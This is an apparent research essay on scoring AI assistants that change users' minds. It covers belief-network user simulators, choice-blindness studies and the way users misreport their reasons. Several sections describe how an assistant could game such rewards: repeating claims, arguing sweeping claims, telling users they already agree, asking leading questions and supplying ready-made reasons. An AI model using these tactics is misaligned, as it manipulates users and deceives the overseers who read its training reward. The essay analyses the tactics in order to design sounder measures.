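To predict the pattern of changes, a developer needs to know how the claims connect. In the example, the user supplied the probabilities, but few real users would. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt estimated a network of attitudes from survey answers. They used it to preregister predictions of which attitudes would change, and by how much, in two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. However, a network estimated from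 a whole sample may not describe any one person in it. Brandt says in an interview with the Niskanen Center that the beliefs that go together in society often aren't the ones people see as connected in their own thinking.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* comes closest to what a developer would need, because it combines belief networks with conversations between people and an AI. In the standard set-up, a participant rates a claim from 0 to 100, GPT-5 argues the opposite side over four messages, and the participant rates the claim again after each message. The data set contains 255 conversations. In 84 of them, all about whether social media are making people stupid, participants also rated several related beliefs before and after the conversation.

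In 44 of these 84 conversations, the participant barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's side on the main claim. In the other 40, the participant ended about 44 points closer, usually after a large early jump and a partial retreat. The repeated ratings captured this pattern, which a before-and-after comparison would miss. A developer who took ratings halfway through would therefore overestimate how much some users had changed. The researchers didn't ask about related beliefs after each message, so they can't tell from their data whether people gave up a premise before they gave up the conclusion. They also don't report how far the related beliefs moved, which is the most important figure here.

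To build the networks, the researchers had a language model propose four related beliefs for each claim and the links between them. For the claim about social media, one was that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens people's attention spans. A second model estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult would be to give each possible combination of true and false answers, and the researchers calculated the conditional probabilities from those estimates. After they removed beliefs with no path to the main claim, the 27 networks averaged 3.45 related beliefs each.

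The researchers used these networks to simulate users. At every turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into at most five separate claims and rates each one's direction, relevance and style of persuasion. A formula then shifts the odds of the beliefs that each claim targets. For a supporting claim,

new odds = old odds × (1 + f × u)

where f combines the claim's relevance with its rhetorical strength, and u runs from 0 for a neutral claim to 1 for a fully supportive one. In the bicycle-lane example, the odds that most customers don't drive start at 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. If f is 0.5 and u is 0.8, the odds rise to 0.6, so R falls from 0.70 to about 0.63. With the links unchanged, H falls from 0.80 to 0.77. The formula also handles arguments like argument 3, because the model can label a claim as being about the link between two beliefs instead of about either belief.

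Finally, a language model writes the simulated user's reply to fit the updated beliefs. The researchers compared this simulator with two plain language models playing the user, one with a description of the network's structure in its prompt.

To test how well the simulators predicted real people, the researchers gave each one a participant's starting beliefs and compared its final beliefs with those of another participant who had started with similar beliefs. They found a match for 76 of the 84 participants. The score averages the errors on the main claim, on the related beliefs, and on the changes in those beliefs.

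| Predictor | Average error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Network-based simulator | 0.1429 |
| Language model with the network described in its prompt | 0.1450 |
| Plain language model | 0.1454 |
| Another participant with similar starting beliefs | 0.1507 |

The best and worst simulators differ by a quarter of a percentage point on a single topic, and the researchers call the result a pilot signal. All of the simulators predicted a user's reactions better than another human's reactions did, but that is a weak baseline because one person's reactions are a noisy guide to anyone else's. The overall size of the errors matters more, because a prediction that is typically off by about 14 points can't reliably distinguish a user who should have moved 15 points from one who shouldn't have moved at all.

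The simulators differed much more when the persuader offered no argument. The researchers had the persuader send the same sentence every turn, stating that the proposition was true or that it was false. The plain language model moved 7.6 points further with this repetition than when GPT-5 argued with it, and the model with the network in its prompt moved 9.8 points further. The network-based simulator moved 6.9 points less, though it still moved. In one extreme case, a plain model's agreement that governments should have the right to censor the internet started at 3%. It stayed there after the conversation with GPT-5 but rose to 92% after repetition.

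The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best. Among six persuaders, including five leading language models, repetition ranked first or second with the two plain simulators and last with the network-based one. An assistant trained to persuade plain simulated users could therefore learn to repeat itself. Describing the network in the prompt didn't stop repetition from ranking high, which suggests that the belief calculation has to happen outside the language model.

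This result shouldn't count as evidence about people. The researchers didn't test repetition alone on human participants, and their formula makes the network-based simulator respond weakly to messages without reasoning, emotion or authority. Real users might give in to repetition, at least in the beliefs they report.

### How an assistant or a user could game the score

In the bicycle-lane example, an assistant could raise S by telling users what to think about cafés and pavements too. The ratings would then measure whether the user had accepted three assertions instead of one. But explaining the consequences of an argument can be helpful, so a developer wouldn't want to forbid it. In the inequality experiment, telling people that two issues were connected didn't change their beliefs about the second, but giving them facts about it did. An assistant trained on spillover would therefore probably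 learn to argue for each related claim directly.

To counter this, the developer could score only the claims that the assistant didn't discuss. Costello and colleagues' overlap check, which used one prompt to compare a participant's theory with all 15 others, is a simple model for this. But a transcript can influence an answer about a claim it never mentions. One sweeping statement from the assistant, such as "streets with fewer cars do better in every way", might shift dozens of related ratings in the right direction.

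Users can also raise the score on their own. Someone who has just conceded an argument about shops can easily guess which way they are expected to move sliders about cafés and pavements. Asking the same questions beforehand makes guessing even easier, because the user then knows what to watch for.

Drawing hidden questions at random would weaken the first of these strategies. Suppose the assistant can add 20 points to a related claim by arguing for it in one sentence. If the score always averages the same two claims, that sentence adds 10 points to S. If the developer draws two claims from a bank of 20, this claim has only a one-in-ten chance of being drawn, so the sentence adds 1 point on average. The assistant would have to argue for many more claims to gain as much, and users would notice the padding.

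Random draws have two weaknesses. A sweeping claim that moves all 20 ratings by 5 points still adds 5 points whichever two the developer draws. The assistant also can't see the questions during a conversation, but over many conversations it can learn which extra claims increase its reward. The developer would have to keep replacing the questions, and hold some back from training to see whether the spillover extended to them.

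Control propositions are the main defence against sweeping claims. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) used them to study AI agents whose stated beliefs had become more extreme during an experiment. To rule out numerical drift and sycophancy, the researchers gave the agents the same questionnaire about a related belief and about one they considered unimportant. The related belief rose together with the main one, while the unimportant one stayed low and fairly stable. This is reasonable evidence against uniform drift but weaker evidence against sycophancy, because an agent trying to please could also agree more with everything on one side of an issue without changing its answers on unrelated subjects.

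Controls should therefore be close to the subject. "Bicycle lanes reduce injuries to cyclists" is better than a claim about the moon landings, because a user who has merely decided to side with bicycle lanes will want to rate it higher. Unwelcome consequences of an argument may be even better. If parking moves to side streets, as argument 3 suggests, "The streets behind the shops will fill up with parked cars" should become more likely. A user who followed the argument would raise their rating of that claim, while one who was just going along with the assistant would probably lower it or leave it alone. An assistant could still point out the consequence itself, but that would at least leave users better informed.

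Some people move away from the assistant's position because they misread it. Wu and colleagues asked participants which side the AI had taken, and found that those who moved away from its position had often misidentified it, more so when the AI expressed low confidence. A developer could ask users one question about what the assistant was arguing, then set those conversations aside instead of scoring them as failures.

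### What the questions cost

The 2024 conspiracy experiments give a rough estimate of how long such ratings take. Participants in the first experiment rated 18 theories before and after the conversation, and took 31 minutes on average. Participants in the two later samples didn't do these ratings, and averaged 24 and 28 minutes. The difference is about 5 to 11 seconds per rating, although the later samples answered some extra questions of their own. At that rate, rating three related claims before and after would take between half a minute and a minute. Paid participants will put up with that, but someone who wants help with a spreadsheet probably won't, and the people who do answer may be unusually patient or agreeable.

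Repeated questions can also change the answers. The belief-tracing researchers warn that asking for a rating repeatedly may encourage people to settle on a number and stick to it. A developer could reduce both problems by asking each user about only one or two claims and combining the results. With 1,000 users and 20 claims, one question each would give 50 answers per claim. That would be enough to detect a large average spillover, but not to score any single conversation, so the developer could use the results for an audit but not as a reward.

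Building the network also takes a lot of work. With four related beliefs and the main claim, there are 32 combinations of true and false answers to estimate, and with ten related beliefs there are 2,048. The belief-tracing researchers built networks for 27 claims in advance and say that doing so for every proposition may be impractical at scale. An assistant's users can disagree with it about anything, so a language model would have to build most of the networks on demand, with nobody checking them.

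An unchecked network would also be unfair to people whose circumstances differ from the average. Hamid's customers come in vans to collect tiles, so what most shoppers do has little bearing on whether a lane would hurt his street. A network based on a typical adult would predict a large change in his confidence, and he would score lower for not showing it. Asking him for his own conditional probabilities would fix this, but it would take several more questions at the end of an argument he never asked for.

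## Choice blindness: sincere reasons that are not the real causes

A user who credits argument 1 but leaves their rating of its premise unchanged may be sincere, though a developer might suspect them of inventing the reason to be agreeable. People often confabulate, meaning they give a reason in good faith that wasn't the cause of their choice or change of view. Psychologists have shown this in experiments where they controlled the cause.

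### How people arrive at their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another of their studies, which is closer to persuasion, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the passage thought it had increased the impact. A user could likewise credit an argument that had no effect on their change of mind.

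Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people infer the causes of their judgements from what seems plausible, rather than observing them, so they are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Arguments usually are both, which fits the finding that conspiracy believers' stated reasons agreed with experimental results at the group level. Users would be more likely to misidentify the cause when it was the order of the arguments or the assistant's tone. An assistant could therefore learn to rely on order or tone without users ever naming them.

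The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other factors may have influenced the choices. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective. It also argues that their own data don't hold up after accounting for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what a researcher expects.

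### Switching the choice

Choice-blindness experiments give stronger evidence because the researchers secretly switch what a person chose and then ask for the reasons. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) describes the original version, in which 120 people chose the more attractive of two faces in 15 pairs of photographs. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. One explanation was "I chose her because she had dark hair", which can't have been why the person picked the other face.

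In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) used word frequencies and a statistical measure of meaning to compare the reasons people gave for real and switched choices. They found very few differences. A program that scores only the text of a user's reason would probably also be poor at telling the two kinds of reason apart.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the switch on a task that developers already use to train assistants. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies, picked the better reply in each pair, and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page labeled the rejected reply as the one they had picked. People did not point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases.

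In one comparison, a participant chose a reply that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about brightness. This explanation would get a high reason-match score, even though the participant had just rejected the reply it describes.

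Some explanations fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, so people may have remembered more than they said. Wu also cites pupil-size measurements suggesting that some people notice a switch without mentioning it. But a developer who sees only the written explanation can't tell whether the person noticed.

### Altering political opinions

People have little stake in strangers' faces or chatbot replies. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, ran two experiments on political opinions, with 140 and 232 participants who were mostly in their early twenties. Both followed the same steps:

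1. The participant marks on a tablet how far they agree with 12 statements, such as that the Swedish state should take schools back from local councils. The scale runs from 0 to 100.
2. The tablet shows four of the answers again, after secretly moving two of them across the midpoint.
3. The participant reads each statement aloud and says whether they agree and how strongly. A random half also explain why. Anyone can press a button to change an answer.
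4. The participant rates the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

People accepted 51.6% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 49.6% in the second. The table shows how far their later ratings moved from their original opinion towards the altered one. Its figures are sums of the researchers' estimates from both experiments combined.

| Response to the altered answer | Shift minutes later (points) | Shift a week later (points) |
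|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, gave no reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it, gave reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted it, gave no reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it, gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |

When people had accepted an altered answer, their rating minutes later was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original opinion 73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. A week later, the figures were still 41% and 47%. For answers the tablet hadn't altered, ratings crossed the midpoint between 11% and 17% of the time.

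The effect of giving reasons is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers randomly chose who had to explain their answers, but participants chose whether to accept or correct the altered answers. Those who had to give reasons corrected 53% and 56% of the alterations in the two experiments, compared with 44% and 46% for the others. The people who accepted an alteration may therefore have differed between the two groups from the start.

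The safer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the participant corrected it. By that measure, giving reasons added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. Asking for reasons may have helped some people notice the alteration while moving those who missed it further from their original view.

The amount of explaining didn't seem to matter much either. In the second experiment, participants spent 93 seconds on average giving their reasons. Those who accepted an altered answer didn't shift further if they talked for longer, but those who eventually corrected it shifted slightly more if they had taken longer. The researchers' impression was that they often began defending the altered answer before realising it was wrong.

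Strandberg and colleagues don't consider the shifts irrational. A participant has a memory of one answer and what looks like a record of another. If the original was 75, the screen shows 25, and the person trusts both equally, they should settle on 50, a shift of 25 points, which is close to what the researchers found. Participants also hear themselves argue for the altered answer, which gives them further evidence that they believe it. Alternatively, they may have felt committed to a position after defending it aloud to the experimenter.

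### Who notices the alteration

Thoughtful or politically engaged users may be no more likely than others to catch such errors. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and Johansson (2019) altered three answers for each of 118 participants, who corrected 58.4% of them. Only the extremity of the attitude predicted whether participants corrected an answer. How central the attitude was and how committed they were to it did not predict correction, nor did their political awareness, liking for consistency or enjoyment of demanding thought.

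In the second 2018 experiment, people also corrected more alterations when they had been more confident in their answers or scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Self-rated political involvement made no difference. Users with moderate views are probably the easiest to mislead about what they think, and they are also the easiest for an assistant to move across the midpoint.

### Why honesty isn't enough

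This means that a reward based on stated reasons can rest on an honest answer that is wrong. Suppose Ruth changed her mind about bicycle lanes because the assistant sounded sure of itself, but she sincerely believes that the argument about customers on foot convinced her. Her reason would match the transcript and might be new to her, so it could pass both corrections described earlier. Paying users to be honest, as peer prediction does, wouldn't help, because Ruth is already being honest.

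The developer would then reward the assistant for an argument that did not change the user's mind. If this happened at random, it would mostly add noise to the training. It would do more harm if the real cause was something the assistant could repeat, such as sounding sure, because each success would reinforce that behaviour while users kept crediting the arguments.

### How asking for reasons could create the change

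Asking a user why their view changed may also alter the view. Imagine a seventh user, Lena, who is 60% confident that bicycle lanes hurt shops. After the three arguments she writes, "Hm, maybe." The assistant replies, "It sounds as though you now think the shops will be fine. What changed your mind?" Lena looks for an answer, settles on the argument about customers on foot, and explains it in her own words. The developer records a concession and a matching reason, and Lena may come to believe what she wrote. A check for reasons worded by the assistant would find nothing, because the assistant supplied only the claim that her view had changed.

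None of the experiments described here tested this exact exchange. Strandberg and colleagues' participants saw what looked like their own answer on a screen, whereas the assistant would tell Lena about her supposed change, and she could object or scroll up to check. But she never gave a clear answer that the assistant's claim would contradict.

An assistant may have a strong incentive to learn this tactic. In Scientific American's *How Political Opinions Change*, one of the 2018 researchers and a colleague suggest that the alterations work because people don't get defensive about an opinion they think is already theirs. An assistant that tells a user they already agree may therefore avoid the defensiveness it would have to overcome by arguing. Deception may not be necessary. In *Exploring the mechanism of choice blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues conclude that the procedure works without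 it, although they say it is unclear how well the effects generalise.

Other evidence suggests that a neutral request for reasons is less risky. Strandberg and colleagues' participants also explained answers that the tablet hadn't altered, and those opinions barely moved. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, asked some people to give reasons before stating their opinions on six issues in British politics and found very limited effects. Telling someone falsely what they think is probably more dangerous than asking for their reasons, though asking may strengthen the effect of the false statement.

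Even neutral questions can do harm. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a 1993 study in which people's assessments of their romantic relationship shifted after they listed reasons why it was going well or badly. One explanation is that people mention whatever is easiest to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. In a related study from 1984, people who hadn't analysed their reasons made better predictions about their relationship. A user who holds a sensible view for reasons that are hard to express might similarly talk themselves out of it.

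Testing the question on simulated users first could be misleading. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, and nine of them accepted the claim at most 1.5% of the time. But the models could still see their original reasoning in the conversation. When Wu had them initially state only their choice, without reasons, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. In a separate test, Wu identified each choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, and the typical model gave in 91.4% of the time. A simulated user could therefore seem to resist false claims about its views but still concede under mild pressure.

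### If the view really has changed

The philosophers Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett argue that at least some of these people aren't mistaken about what they prefer. They distinguish "choice error", in which a person is wrong about their own choice, from "choice change", in which the experiment gives them a new preference and they describe it correctly. If choice change has occurred, someone who chose grapefruit jam and then defends cinnamon-apple does prefer cinnamon-apple by then, but hasn't noticed that their preference has changed.

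Later behaviour gives this reading some support. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson and colleagues, 2013), people chose between the same faces a second time, and after a switch they more often picked the face they had first rejected. The political opinions that persisted for a week also suggest that people weren't merely playing along. But *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that, when its 100 participants missed a switch, only 20% of their responses implied a significant change of preference, while 62% were consistent with the original preference. The philosophers themselves doubt that a single reading fits every case.

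Some people may not have had a settled view to be wrong about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who rate text for AI training often answer without a real opinion or form one on the spot. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

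Choice change makes a user's reasons more respectable, but those reasons may still not be what changed the user's mind. Lena might sincerely and correctly explain why she now thinks the shops will be fine, yet be wrong about what changed her mind, which was the assistant's claim that she had already changed it. A developer who rewards the assistant for persuading people with arguments needs to know what caused the change as well as the user's present reasons.

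### Explaining a change after a real argument

These experiments show that people can sincerely give the wrong reason, but they don't show how often this happens after a genuine argument, so they don't establish that half of users' reasons are false. Strandberg and colleagues gave participants no arguments for the altered answers, so people had to come up with their own. A user who has just read three arguments has real causes to choose from, and can often remember considering one of them.

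Two older studies that Nisbett and Wilson describe are closer to that situation. In one, from 1931, people tried to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter casually set one cord swinging, which led many of them to turn it into a pendulum. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that other tests had shown to be useless. They all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. A user who reads three arguments could make the same mistake, crediting the most memorable one when another had changed their mind.

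In the other study, from 1973, high-school students discussed busing children to integrate schools, and a student secretly working for the researchers argued against their position. Their opinions moved sharply, and most who had supported busing ended up opposing it. They then remembered having opposed it all along. None reported that the discussion had changed their view, and some thought it had supported their original position.

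If an assistant's users behave similarly, a developer who only asks them whether their view changed will miss some of the largest changes. The students would have answered "my view stayed the same", which earns nothing under c × M even though a real argument had persuaded them. Recording a rating before the conversation solves part of this problem. Showing users their accurate rating before asking for reasons might also stop them from explaining an opinion they never held.

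### Asking only a random half of users

A developer can measure what the reason question does by putting it to a random half of users. Everyone rates the claim before the conversation and again later, and

effect of asking = average change among users who were asked − average change among users who were not

Both averages have to cover everyone in the group, even users who skipped the question or denied that their view had changed. Leaving them out would repeat the problem in the political experiments, where the people who accepted an alteration might have differed between the groups.

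In *Just the Facts*, the conspiracy study, participants explained their second rating only after giving it, so the question couldn't affect that rating, though it could affect later ones. A developer who wants to measure persuasion without that influence could use the same order, then take a third rating from both comparison groups to see whether giving reasons had strengthened or weakened the change.

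The effect may be small, since the political experiments found a difference of about 3 points across all altered answers. If changes in rating have a standard deviation of 25 points, the developer needs about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

The interface should also ask the question, in fixed and neutral wording such as "Did your view change or stay the same, and why?" If the assistant wrote its own version, training could turn it into the leading question that Lena received. Even with fixed wording, the assistant could tell users that they had changed their minds before the question appeared. Both halves would hear this, so comparing them wouldn't reveal its effect. To measure that effect, the developer would need a second random split, in which a filter removes the assistant's statements about what the user now believes from half of the conversations.

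## Assistants that supply the reasons users report

In Lena's conversation, the assistant only told her that she had changed her mind, and she found the reason herself. An assistant can also supply the reason, which is harder to rule out because arguing means giving reasons. Every argument in A came from the assistant. When a user repeats one of them, the developer sees much the same text whether the user followed the argument or only remembered the sentence.

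Better matching wouldn't solve this, because a copy is the closest possible match. That is why Pilar scored 1.0 for repeating the assistant's line and Ruth scored 0.9 for paraphrasing it.

The incentive to coach is also strongest with the users who understood least. If an assistant can get any user to report a supplied sentence worth 1.0, it gains only 0.1 with Ruth but 0.9 with Owen, who wasn't paying attention.

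### Five ways to put a reason in front of a user

Suppose Pilar is half listening and only argument 3, that parking can move to side streets, reassures her. The table shows five things the assistant could do with argument 1, that most customers arrive on foot. The replies and scores are hypothetical.

| What the assistant does | The reason Pilar gives | M | What she has understood |
|---|---|---|---|
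| Presents the argument | "Apparently a lot of people walk there" | 0.6 | The premise, but not why it matters |
| Ends with a summary | "What matters to a shop is footfall, and footfall doesn't need parking" | 1.0 | The conclusion, without the condition it depends on |
| Tells her what convinced her | "The point about people walking" | 0.8 | No more than before |
| Asks a leading question | "Yes, finding out that most customers walk" | 0.9 | No more than before |
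| Offers a ready-made reply | "I hadn't realised most customers walk, so losing the parking matters less" | 1.0 | Perhaps nothing, if she taps it unread |

Presenting the argument is legitimate, but it earns the lowest score here because Pilar has to find her own words and hasn't thought very hard.

The summary could help Pilar by connecting walking to parking, which she hadn't done, but it leaves out the condition that makes the argument work. A street where people walk can have footfall without parking, but a garden centre on a ring road gets nearly all its visitors by car. If someone asked Pilar about the garden centre, her sentence would lead her to the wrong answer.

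A summary can also move a user too far. In the earlier worked example, argument 1 should lower a user's confidence that lanes hurt shops from 80% to 61%. A user who treats the summary as a second argument of equal strength would end up near 38%, even though the summary adds no new evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove a related result about a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the user's guess. If the user updates by Bayes' rule but treats those examples as independent evidence, they become increasingly certain of the guess and, on average, get no closer to the truth.

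When the assistant writes "It sounds as though the point about walking is what changed your mind", it makes a claim about Pilar, not just about shops. The claim is false, but it is plausible and she has no strong reason to object. Her score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, even though her explanation of why she changed her mind, which was only vague before, is now wrong.

The leading question is "Was it finding out that most customers walk that made you less worried?" It looks more respectful, because she could answer no. It also gets her to state the reason herself, which may make her more attached to it. The assistant writes all of the ready-made reply, which appears as a button under the question. That reply is well expressed and links walking to parking, so even a careful human reader would probably rate it above Ruth's.

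### Writing with a machine's opinions

Experiments that offer people ready-made answers when asking for their reasons are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from autocomplete, where a model suggests how to continue a sentence and the writer can accept with a key press. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

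People using the favourable model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants who had a model wrote 63% of their sentences without its help, and only 11.5% came entirely from the model.

Their opinions also shifted, but by less. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable model thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, and the survey answers by about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but it suggests that supplied wording changes what people write more than what they think. If so, a developer who scores written reasons would be using the measure that the assistant's wording affects more.

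The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved further towards the model's side than those of people who took four to six minutes (0.38 compared with 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1). The researchers didn't assign writing times, so hurried writers may differ in other ways. Still, users answering a pop-up question about their reasons will usually be in a hurry.

Only 30% of participants whose views ran against the model's suggestions noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10% of those whose views matched them. The model's influence appeared from the first sentence of the post and didn't grow as the post went on, as it might have if the model's arguments had been gradually persuading people.

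A larger follow-up compared reading a model's arguments with writing with its suggestions. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group saw the model's arguments as a list before they started writing. The list had a weaker effect, which suggests that the information in the arguments explains only part of the shift.

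The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who didn't accept any suggested words. Reading the suggestions may therefore be enough to cause it, although the researchers can't yet say why. People may infer their opinion from what they have written, adjust it to avoid contradicting themselves, or find the suggested points easier to recall.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks in advance, on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. They warned some people beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift. A notice that an assistant may suggest reasons to users would probably not help much either.

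In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately made the models one-sided and measured attitudes soon after the writing. The results show how easily supplied wording can influence people, but not how often an ordinary assistant influences them this way.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

A user who adopts the assistant's reason may come to think of it as their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for short ideas on practical problems, such as reducing plastic in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. Participants had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the explanations, so they explained some of the chatbot's ideas on their own. When they had the chatbot, they could only paste in its text and delete parts of it, which kept its contributions separate from theirs.

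About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often participants were right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
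|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Guessing would give 50%. When people had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they usually remembered it as their own. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

These were ideas for solving problems, and people may remember the source of an argument that changed their mind better than the source of a suggestion about plastic. A user who answers straight after a conversation can probably still say which points the assistant made, so the result is a bigger problem for a developer who asks about reasons days later.

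People can also understand a reason after forgetting where they got it. Most people can't say where they learned that smoking causes cancer, but they understand it well enough. For a developer, asking users "Did you think of this yourself?" is a poor test for coaching, particularly when they have reworded the assistant's reason.

### Asking from a separate interface

The previous section suggested that the interface ask for reasons in fixed, neutral wording, which would keep the assistant from putting a ready-made reply under the question. Much of the protection comes from the neutral wording, as an experiment on eyewitness memory shows.

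In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. Some people answered on an online form, some answered a scripted chatbot, and others answered a chatbot that used a language model to agree with their answers and elaborate on them.

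| Questioning after the video | False memories straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agrees and elaborates | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. The form and the scripted chatbot asked the same questions, and their immediate results didn't differ significantly, so moving a leading question from the chat to a form probably wouldn't make it much safer. The agreeable chatbot did worse than both, which suggests that an assistant shouldn't praise or expand on a user's stated reason before the interface has recorded it. However, remembering a video is different from explaining a change of mind, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree even with wrong answers.

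An assistant can defeat a separate interface by giving users the answer before the question appears. Pilar would repeat her line in any interface. A developer could prevent copying by hiding the conversation while users answer, but this would favour short, catchy lines because users would have to remember them.

The interface could also ask users to think about where their reason came from. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* compared students who used ChatGPT freely with students who also had a reflection step. Those with the reflection step scored 0.21 on an index of self-serving attribution (the tendency to take credit for successes and blame something else for failures), while the others scored 0.42. Reflection may therefore make users more candid about the assistant's part. But if the assistant often wrote "as you pointed out" about reasons it had supplied,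 users could still conclude that those reasons were their own.

### Discounting copied words

A developer could reduce the score for any part of a reason that copies the assistant:

discounted match = M × (1 − v)

where v is the share of the user's words that fall in copied runs of, say, five words or more. Pilar's line has a v of 1 and earns nothing. Ruth's paraphrase keeps its 0.9. The discount would also catch a ready-made reply that Pilar sent unchanged, provided the developer counts the button's text as part of what the assistant wrote.

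But Pilar only needs to write "Shops live off passers-by, and passers-by don't park". That sentence copies no run of words from the assistant, still matches its summary, and shows no more understanding than the original line. An assistant could encourage this by ending with "How would you put that in your own words?", which sounds like good teaching. It could also make the same point in three ways, so that the user remembers a blend of them. Rewording is when Zindulka and colleagues' participants lost track of the AI's ideas. The autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions would also have shown little or no copying, even though their attitudes had shifted.

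The discount also penalises honest users. Someone who quotes the assistant's sentence and explains where it goes wrong has done more thinking than Pilar, but loses credit for every quoted word. Excluding quoted text from the score would be fairer than penalising it, and would catch Pilar's original line just as well.

### Asking about a new case

The developer could test whether the user can apply the reason, rather than judge its wording. The interface describes two shops and asks whether losing the parking outside would hurt each one. The first is a bakery beside a railway station, where argument 1 applies, and the second is the garden centre, where it doesn't. Ruth gets both right. Pilar, going by her line about footfall, thinks neither shop would suffer.

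Hamid also gets both right, and he had already supplied a case when he brought up the tile shops. On this test he gets credit for understanding an argument he had good reason to reject, without the need for a lenient matcher. However, he could probably have answered correctly before the conversation. To know what the assistant contributed, the developer would need to test users on a different pair of cases beforehand, or compare them with users who never saw argument 1. With only two yes-or-no cases, a user who guesses also has a one in four chance of passing.

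Some evidence suggests that a new task can distinguish people who worked with an AI's arguments from people who merely adopted them. *Borrowed or kept?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 900 people to one of three ways of writing an essay. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, then compare the AI's points with their own, record a disagreement and rewrite the text themselves. Another group was told to use the AI's output with minimal changes. The third group had no AI. After 15 to 20 minutes, everyone wrote a second essay without AI. The essays were about banning cars from city centres and the four-day week, in either order.

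Raters scored the reasoning in each essay from 1 to 7 without knowing which group the writer was in. On the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than people who had never used AI. People who had started with their own outline scored 0.59 points higher than the adopters and no lower than those who had never used AI.

The main analysis covers 659 of the 900 people, but the gap between adopters and people without AI was about the same in an analysis of all 900. The new essay was on a different subject, so it measured general reasoning. A test of whether someone can apply one particular argument might separate the groups more clearly or less clearly. The difference between the two AI groups, 0.45 standard deviations, is too small for scoring individuals. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the outline group would outscore a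 randomly chosen adopter only about 62% of the time.

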